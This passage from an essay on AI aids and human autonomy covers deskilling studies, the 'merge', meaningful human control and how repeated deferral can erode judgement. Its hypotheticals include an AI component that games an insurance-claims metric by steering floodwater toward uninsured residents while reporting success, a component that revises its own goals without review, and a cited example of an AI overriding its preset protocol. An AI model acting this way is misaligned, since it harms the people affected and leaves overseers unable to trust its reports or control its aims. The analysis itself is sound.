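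But questions alone may not be enough. Fan also reviews a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues compared different kinds of AI feedback among 329 students. The odds that students revised their work were nearly three times as high with direct suggestions as with prompts that only asked them to reflect, and a mixture of the two worked best. Beginners often didn't know what to do with a purely reflective question. The result concerns revising coursework, but someone new to a moral problem may also need to hear a few relevant considerations before she can answer Socratic questions about it.

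### When more options don't help

Raz held that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, not the largest possible one. His man in the pit, who can make only trivial choices such as when to eat, would gain no autonomy from more choices of that kind. Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* argues that limits on choice sometimes prevent paralysis. An assistant that narrows four hundred flats to eight may help someone choose, if the eight differ in ways she cares about.

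A new option can also remove an old one. Telakivi and colleagues note that as AI aids spread, more of society's essential functions will rely on them, and people will find it hard to live without them, as they now do with smartphones. If every applicant for Reko's job used a planning app and employers set the workload accordingly, he could no longer manage without one.

AI aids might also lead their users to the same choices. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI made individual writers' stories more creative but also more alike. People can choose alike and still make their own choices, since each may have good reasons to wear a seat belt, for example. Convergence is more worrying if people who want different things choose alike, because then the aid probably explains their choices better than their own reasons do. Researchers could test for this by giving the aid to people with very different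 values and seeing whether their choices still differed.

### Competence that belongs to the pair

An ability may also belong to the person and the device together, so that the person loses it without the device. Cavalli argues in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* that autonomy is a matter of degree and always relies on support from the environment. Depending on an aid, like depending on a pacemaker, need not make someone less autonomous.

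But unlike a pacemaker, an AI aid may take over the practice through which people learn and keep a skill. The most direct research on how often this happens comes from medicine and education.

### Doctors who look for growths with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. According to the medical review *Colorectal Cancer*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants found that AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma by 20% in relative terms.

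Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined how well doctors found adenomas without AI after they had started using it. They studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres, where the software was on or off depending on the date. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it.

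In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table compares the two studies, but the Norwegian one counted polyps at least 5 millimetres across instead of adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
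|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In Norway, AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After they stopped, their results were not significantly different from their results before they used it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results neither improved nor worsened.

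Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the studies' results differ because of when the doctors' performance was measured. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so they may have become used to waiting for it to mark the screen. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so any such habit may have faded. If so, the Polish doctors had become less attentive but had not lost their skill.

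Neither study is conclusive. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, and the number of examinations at the four centres nearly doubled, with more patients coming from waiting lists. The Polish doctors also did no better with AI than before it arrived, so something else may have made adenomas rarer or harder to find that winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the Polish result an early signal. In Norway, three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which came about 17 months after the first. Beginners might have improved over that time anyway, so an unchanged result could hide some lost learning.

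### Learning with AI

Randomised trials in education give stronger evidence about people who are still learning a skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In each, some participants worked on problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning before everyone attempted three final problems on their own.

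In the first experiment, on fractions, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone. Part of that gap may have arisen because the researchers' exclusions left weaker participants in the AI group. The second experiment corrected this and found a smaller difference, 71% against 77%. In the third, on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%, and people who had used AI skipped more questions (8% against 1%).

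How people used the assistant seems to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not have caused the difference, although the groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand. Liu and colleagues also tested people only minutes after removing the AI, so the loss may not last.

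A trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan reviews, avoids self-selection. About a thousand secondary school pupils practised mathematics, some with a chatbot that gave answers, some with a version that gave hints, and some without AI. Compared with pupils without AI, those given answers did 48% better in practice but 17% worse in an exam taken alone. Those given hints did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. Practice scores are therefore a poor measure of what a pupil has learned.

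AI can also leave people better off after they stop using it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) tested undergraduates who studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those who had AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. Fan reports that most of the gain went to students who had asked the AI to explain ideas, and that students who had the AI write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

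Other results are less encouraging. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers did a learning task. Those who had AI were not significantly faster at the task and scored 17% lower on a later test without it. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* reports a working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu, who followed 26,811 Chinese pupils over 30 months. AI raised their homework scores by 18% and lowered their closed-book exam scores by 20%.

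Making help slightly harder to get may protect learning. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and that those who asked did worse once it was removed. The paper recommends interfaces that encourage a first attempt or delay the answer.

None of this shows that AI is making whole populations less capable. Fan points out that AI companies have records of millions of conversations but don't know what users can do alone, and that the researchers who test this typically study at most about a thousand people per trial.

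### Three questions for a user

A person who wants to know whether an aid has made her more autonomous can ask what she can now do, what she could still do without it, and whether she can stop using it.

The first of these is about the user herself rather than what the device produces. Riku can now notice that his sister is hurt and decide to apologise. The app has filled Reko's calendar and organised his days better, but it hasn't given him a new ability if he can't say why he is doing half of what is on the calendar.

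She can answer the second question only by trying to do without the aid. Riku could guess what someone is feeling before he looks at the helmet's reading, and take the helmet off for one family dinner a month. An experienced doctor could compare her results on days with and without AI. Feeling confident is a poor substitute for a trial, because a person may not notice a skill fading while the aid makes up for the loss.

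Even if the aid has an off switch, she may not be able to stop using it. Telakivi and colleagues warn that AI extenders can be addictive, because it is hard to go back to a habit that takes more willpower. Her job may also require the aid, or, as with Leggett, someone else may control it. She would learn which of these obstacles she faces by going a week without it.

An aid can be worth having even if the last two answers are bad. Harrell can't speak intelligibly without his implant, but that is no reason to give it up, because he didn't lose any ability through using it that he could have kept. The answers matter more when an aid replaces a skill that its user already had or was learning, and they matter most when that skill is judgement. The taxi driver can still decide whether the app is worth keeping if she forgets the streets, but if Sari loses the habit of making moral decisions, she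 will be less able to judge whether her moral enhancer's advice is good or whether she should stop using it.

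## A person whose thinking is mostly done by AI

Sari handed over only her most demanding moral decisions. Some people in the technology industry expect humans and AI to become so closely joined that AI could contribute to almost every thought a person has. They call this "the merge".

### The proposal to merge with AI

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published a blog post called "The Merge" in 2017. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), he wrote that most guesses about when humans and machines would merge fell between 2025 and 2075. He wrote that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or "figure out what a successful merge looks like" (quoted in The Nation, 2026). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

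The argument for merging with AI is that it will overtake unaided humans, so people can keep their place only by becoming part of it. The newsletter Hyperdimensional similarly argues that humans will struggle to keep their collective grasp on the world unless people and machines merge faster. In 2005, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

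Companies are now working on connecting brains to AI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announces an investment in a research company that Sam Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. It gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". The work is at an early stage. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* reports that the founders are first trying to detect nerve cell behaviour with ultrasound, using proteins to strengthen the signal.

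In 2016 Elon Musk founded Neuralink, which made Brad Smith's implant. Vance's *The Merge* profiles Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and in 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant. Musk long meant it as a warning when he called humanity a "bootloader" for machine intelligence. But in October 2026 he suggested that humanity might count as a success if it spread superintelligence beyond Earth, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026).

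Merge Labs' founders emphasise bandwidth, or how much information can pass between brain and computer, but more bandwidth doesn't make the brain think faster. A merged person could keep pace with other AI systems only if her AI component improved as quickly as they did. As an invented example, suppose her brain and the component each do half of her reasoning at first, and the component's output then doubles every year. After ten years, the component does 1,024 times as much reasoning as her brain, whose share has fallen to about 0.1%.

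In one hypothetical case, Vera, whose thinking is mostly done by AI, runs the flood defences of a river town. When she wonders which embankment to raise, her AI component compares thousands of designs, and the answer comes to her much as a forgotten name comes back. She wants the town to be safe, agrees with the answer and gives the order.

### Whether the brain's share matters

Someone who does only 0.1% of the reasoning may still own the decision, because people already do much of their thinking without being aware of it. Vera, for example, couldn't explain how she recognises her sister's face. Richter points out that humans often don't know what causes their behaviour, so a hybrid agent who had to trace every influence on her decisions would face a standard that no unaided person meets.

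People also delegate thinking to other people. The head of an organisation with a thousand staff does roughly a thousandth of its thinking, which is about the same share as Vera does. The organisation's main policies may still be the head's own if she sets its aims and can stop work that departs from them.

There is also no good unit for measuring the share. If Vera's component checked a million useless designs as well as ten good ones, it would do far more computing, but her part in the decision would be no smaller.

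But both comparisons are incomplete. Vera's unconscious habits grew out of her own life, whereas a company built her component. Staff can tell the head of an organisation that her plan is foolish, disagree with one another in front of her, or resign. These differences matter more than the size of Vera's 0.1% share, which could be enough if it included setting the direction and catching serious mistakes.

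### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have worked on a similar problem in the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, as Wood (2026) recounts in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*. Many governments and researchers adopted the phrase before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant.

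Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offered such a theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that having a person involved isn't enough for meaningful control, because she may only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They start from guidance control, the condition that Rainey applied to speech implants, but allow the mechanism behind an act to include machines and other people. They then set two requirements.

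The first is tracking, which requires a system to respond to the relevant facts and human reasons, so that it would behave differently if either were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take this idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and illustrate it with software that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from those of huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers on the pictures it had been given, but it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf.

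The second is tracing, which requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person who properly understood the system and the moral stakes. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car, but he is responsible for the crash because he chose to drink. Similarly, a pilot relying on an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that it will let him do what he ought to. If it fails through no fault of his, responsibility may trace back to its designers.

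On this theory, it doesn't matter how many devices stand between a person and the result. Vera could therefore have meaningful control even though her brain does little of the reasoning. But the theory requires only that the system track the reasons of some relevant human, who might be a designer or a legislator. A component that tracked its manufacturer's reasons could be under meaningful human control without being under Vera's, so the decision is hers only if the component tracks her reasons.

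*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that tracking bases control mainly on how closely a system's behaviour follows its controller's reasons, and less on a direct causal link between them. But two things can match because either one has adjusted to the other. A thermostat's setting matches the temperature of a room because the thermostat changes the room, and Vera's component might likewise agree with her because it had changed her mind. If she came to want something else for reasons of her own, a component under her control would follow her, whereas one that worked like a thermostat would gradually bring her back to what she wanted before.

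### Extending a will or replacing it

Wood thinks the tracking requirement is too strict. Someone might set his office thermostat to 72°F and forget that a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and could fall ill in the cold. The thermostat can't respond to this moral reason, but the user still controls it, and the mistake is his. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the user and the thermostat together can respond to the colleague's condition, as long as the user can reach the dial in time.

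In Wood's view, control can come from limits that a competent person sets in advance. For example, an anti-tank weapon may be able to distinguish tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A soldier who knows this can keep it away from building sites, use it only at night and restrict it to a small area. Nobody can recall it after launch, but the soldier has decided what it may attack, where and when. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them. On this view, humans need to be in the policy loop but not always in the firing loop.

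Wood therefore distinguishes two kinds of system. With a will-extending system, a person decides what she wants and the machine carries it out. With a will-offloading system, the machine first recommends a decision and the person defers to it, so its judgement replaces hers. Wood's main example of the second kind is software that recommends military targets to analysts. A weapon that nobody can recall may therefore be under better human control than an adviser that can't act. Wood adds that good design and training can let people use such advisers without surrendering their judgement.

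Vera's component extends her will if she decides that no house on the east bank should flood more than once in fifty years, sets a budget and asks for a design. It replaces her will if she goes along with its recommendation about what the town should want from its river. She might use it both ways in one afternoon, so the distinction applies better to uses of a system than to systems themselves.

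Two of Wood's conditions would be hard for Vera to meet. The first is that the user must understand the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. The second is that the system must not learn while in use, because the argument assumes that people have ultimate control over the program. A component that adapted to Vera's brain would be learning all the time.

### What a person may delegate

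Richter approaches delegation by asking what level of decision someone is handing over. The table applies Richter's three levels of autonomy to Vera's work.

| Level | Whether a person may delegate it | In Vera's work |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Almost completely, within limits | How fast each pump runs |
| Strategic | Partly, if people can intervene and stop the process | Which embankment to repair first |
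| Moral | No | Which district to flood if one must flood |

Richter holds that a machine can't take responsibility for a moral decision in Vera's place, but a machine can still make one. Moral choices can also be hard to spot inside strategic ones. If the component ranks repairs by the value of the property they protect, it puts the expensive streets first, and Vera keeps that moral decision only if she notices that the repair schedule contains it.

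*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) instead proposes delegating according to risk, with AI handling routine tasks alone, working under supervision on moderately risky ones, and playing only a supporting role when the stakes are high. This fits many medical decisions but not the pilot's collision-avoidance system. The stakes there are extremely high, but pilots normally defer to the system because they have only a fraction of a second to react.

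Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues that judges and doctors should not hand life-altering decisions to AI, even if it would always reach the same conclusion as human experts, because the people affected deserve a decision-maker who appreciates what is at stake for a human life. Susienka adds that those who hand over such decisions also lose something, because they stop exercising their own moral capacities.

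If Vera's plan would flood a family's street, the family might have the same claim on her. To meet it, she would have to understand what losing a home means, and the plan would have to depend on that understanding. She wouldn't have to calculate the flow of the river. Her part in the reasoning could be very small, as long as it could change the outcome.

### A decision by the pair

Another answer is that the decision belongs to Vera and her component as a group. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, note that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) extends this idea to a person and an AI system, even if the AI is not conscious. They form one collective agent if their goals align, their abilities complement each other and they interact in a stable way.

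Critics object that this counts too many things as part of a mind, a problem they call cognitive bloat. A scholar who uses a search engine to help write an article doesn't form a single mind with its servers. The paper answers that a component counts only if the system can't do its thinking without it and the two are inseparably integrated. A search engine fails this test, but Vera's component would pass easily.

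In the paper's own example, which also involves a flood, human operators and autonomous drones must choose between evacuating civilians and dealing with a fire that threatens nearby buildings. The AI departs from its preset protocol and puts the evacuation first, which the paper treats as a sign of genuine agency. That may well be the right choice, but if Vera had written the protocol, it would be odd to call the departure her decision, just as it would be odd to call a committee's decision the decision of a member it outvoted.

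So the group view may identify who made the decision without showing that the person owns it. The paper avoids this result by requiring the human to keep control of the system's goals. It contrasts this human-AI pair with a human body, which is an agent though its individual cells are not. If the AI began to set the goals, Vera would become more like one of the cells.

### Whether the person can judge the results

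All these answers leave the person in control of something, whether the reasons, the limits, the moral decisions or the goals. The most serious objection is that this control is empty if she can't tell whether the system has done what she wanted, or if the system also changes what she wants.

Suppose Vera's goal is a safe town, and the component reports that flood damage has fallen by 40%. It measures damage by insurance claims, and it has reduced claims by sending water towards people without insurance. Like the software that looked for snow, it has tracked the wrong thing. Vera could discover this by sending someone to look at the damage, without understanding how the component works.

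Other results take too long to appear. Suppose the defences are meant to withstand a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. The chance that no such flood comes in ten years is about 90%, so the streets are almost as likely to stay dry for a decade with weak defences as with strong ones. Vera would need engineers who could test the design some other way, and who didn't all rely on the same component.

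Even when correct answers exist, people may not improve the decisions of an AI that is better than they are. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in decision-making tasks. The combination did better than either alone when the human was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks.

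Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments help explain this pattern. In the first experiment, people rejected about 20% of the chatbot's wrong answers and about 7% of its right ones. The table illustrates what would happen if these rates stayed the same for AI systems of different accuracy and everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one.

| Right answers from the AI, per 100 | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers rejected | Right answers after review |
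|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 4 | 64 |
| 73 | 5 | 5 | 73 |
| 95 | 1 | 7 | 89 |

Review helps only if the AI is right less than about 73% of the time. The limit rises to about 84% with the rates from participants who received rewards and feedback. In practice, people would probably reject fewer answers from a system they knew to be excellent, so they would do less harm but also correct fewer mistakes.

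In some fields, human input may make an AI perform worse. Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it played better as they removed human guidance. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* warns that a human supervisor may be ineffective when a system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities.

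But everyone agrees on what counts as winning a game of chess. People have more to add when the goal is in question, as when a town decides whom to protect first. The recruiters who searched CVs themselves, for example, made fairer lists than the AI did. People could keep contributing in this way even if the AI became better at every calculation, as long as they still set the standard.

### When the goals change too

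For now, humans usually specify an AI agent's final goal and the agent works out the steps towards it, as Chai and Railton observe. They add that the general idea of agency doesn't require this, since humans and other animals revise their final goals as circumstances change. Vera might want her component to revise its final goals too, because a goal she set ten years ago may no longer suit the town.

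The danger is that small revisions add up. The component might replace "a safe town" with "low expected damage", then with "low expected damage for the money spent", and so on. Suppose every revision keeps 99% of what is left of the original goal and nobody reviews the changes. After 100 revisions, about 37% of the original goal remains (0.99 to the power of 100).

| Revisions without review | Share of the original goal left |
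|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |

With one revision a week, the goal would lose almost two-thirds of its original content in under two years. Vera might not notice even if she looked at every revision, because each new version would be 99% the same as the one before. To see the change, she would have to compare the latest version with the original.

The calculation shows only that small changes can add up to a large one without any step looking alarming. Changes to a goal can't really be measured in percentages. Some revisions might restore what earlier ones removed, and a single revision that dropped the poorest district from "the town" could matter more than the other 99 combined.

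A large change isn't always a loss of control, either. People may give up most of their early aims over a lifetime and still govern themselves. By Pugh and colleagues' comparison with a raft rebuilt at sea, a goal that had kept only 37% of its original content could still be Vera's own if she could have refused each revision and each made sense to her in light of values she kept. A goal that had kept 90% might not be hers if the component had made the changes without her. Her present approval wouldn't settle the matter, any more than Owen's did.

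### A series of sensible deferrals

Vera might lose control even if the component never touched her goals and always gave excellent advice. Thomas Smith, a law professor, makes this argument in *The Death of Judgment?*, an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). Applied to Vera, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The component's advice is reliably better than her own judgement.
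2. So each time they disagree, it is reasonable for her to defer.
3. Each time she defers, she misses a chance to practise her judgement.
4. After enough deferrals, she can no longer tell when the advice is bad or when she should stop deferring.
5. So a series of reasonable decisions has left her without the capacity she needs for control.

Institutions can speed this up. If Vera's employer asks her to justify her decision only when she rejects the component's advice, she has another reason to accept it. Smith contrasts her situation with what Kant called immaturity, in which people let others think for them because they lack the courage to think for themselves. Telling Vera to be braver wouldn't help, because no single deferral was cowardly or mistaken.

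The third and fourth steps depend on evidence, and the studies of doctors and students suggest that skill loss is a real risk but not inevitable. A critic could also dispute the second step. If deferring damages Vera's judgement, a reasonable person would consider that damage each time, so perhaps not all of the deferrals were reasonable. But each deferral does almost no damage and may bring a large benefit, so considering the damage case by case would hardly ever change what she did. To protect her judgement, she would need a general policy, such as forming her own view in one case out of ten before she sees the advice.

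Another reply is that losing the capacity doesn't matter if the machine is better. Few people regret that they can't navigate by the stars. Smith's answer depends on whose affairs are at stake. When Vera decides how to spend her own savings, she can judge for herself how much taking part in the decision matters, and she may reasonably decide that it isn't worth the trouble. When an official decides for other people, those people have a claim to a decision from someone who holds an office and can answer for it. In Smith's example, this claim belongs to the person in court, so the judge can't give it up to save time. The judge may use a machine's analysis, but she must do more than sign it; she must adopt it as her own.

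The loss may also spread beyond the people who defer. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, describes work by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) on "knowledge collapse". If most people rely on AI recommendations instead of developing their own understanding, a society may get better and better answers while becoming less able to produce new knowledge. Vera would then have trouble getting an independent check of her flood defences, because the engineers she asked would have deferred to AI too.

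Smith concludes that preserving judgement is a problem of institutional design. Vera's employer could ask her for reasons when she accepts advice as well as when she rejects it. It could also have people prepare some of the case files. Smith warns that a system that prepares the record can determine, before any official exercises judgement, which questions come up. Reviewing the results wouldn't reveal this, since the answers to those questions might all be correct.

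Practice leads to more mistakes if officials act on what they decide alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the component is right in 95 cases out of 100 and Vera in 85. If she decided 10 cases in every 100 without it, she would make one extra mistake on average, and someone in the town would suffer from it. She could avoid most of this harm by writing down her own decision and then reading the component's advice before she acts. That would take time, and the benefit would be hard to see. Smith expects the benefit to become harder to measure as machines improve. If the component made one serious mistake in ten years, the exercise would seem like a waste of time in the other nine.
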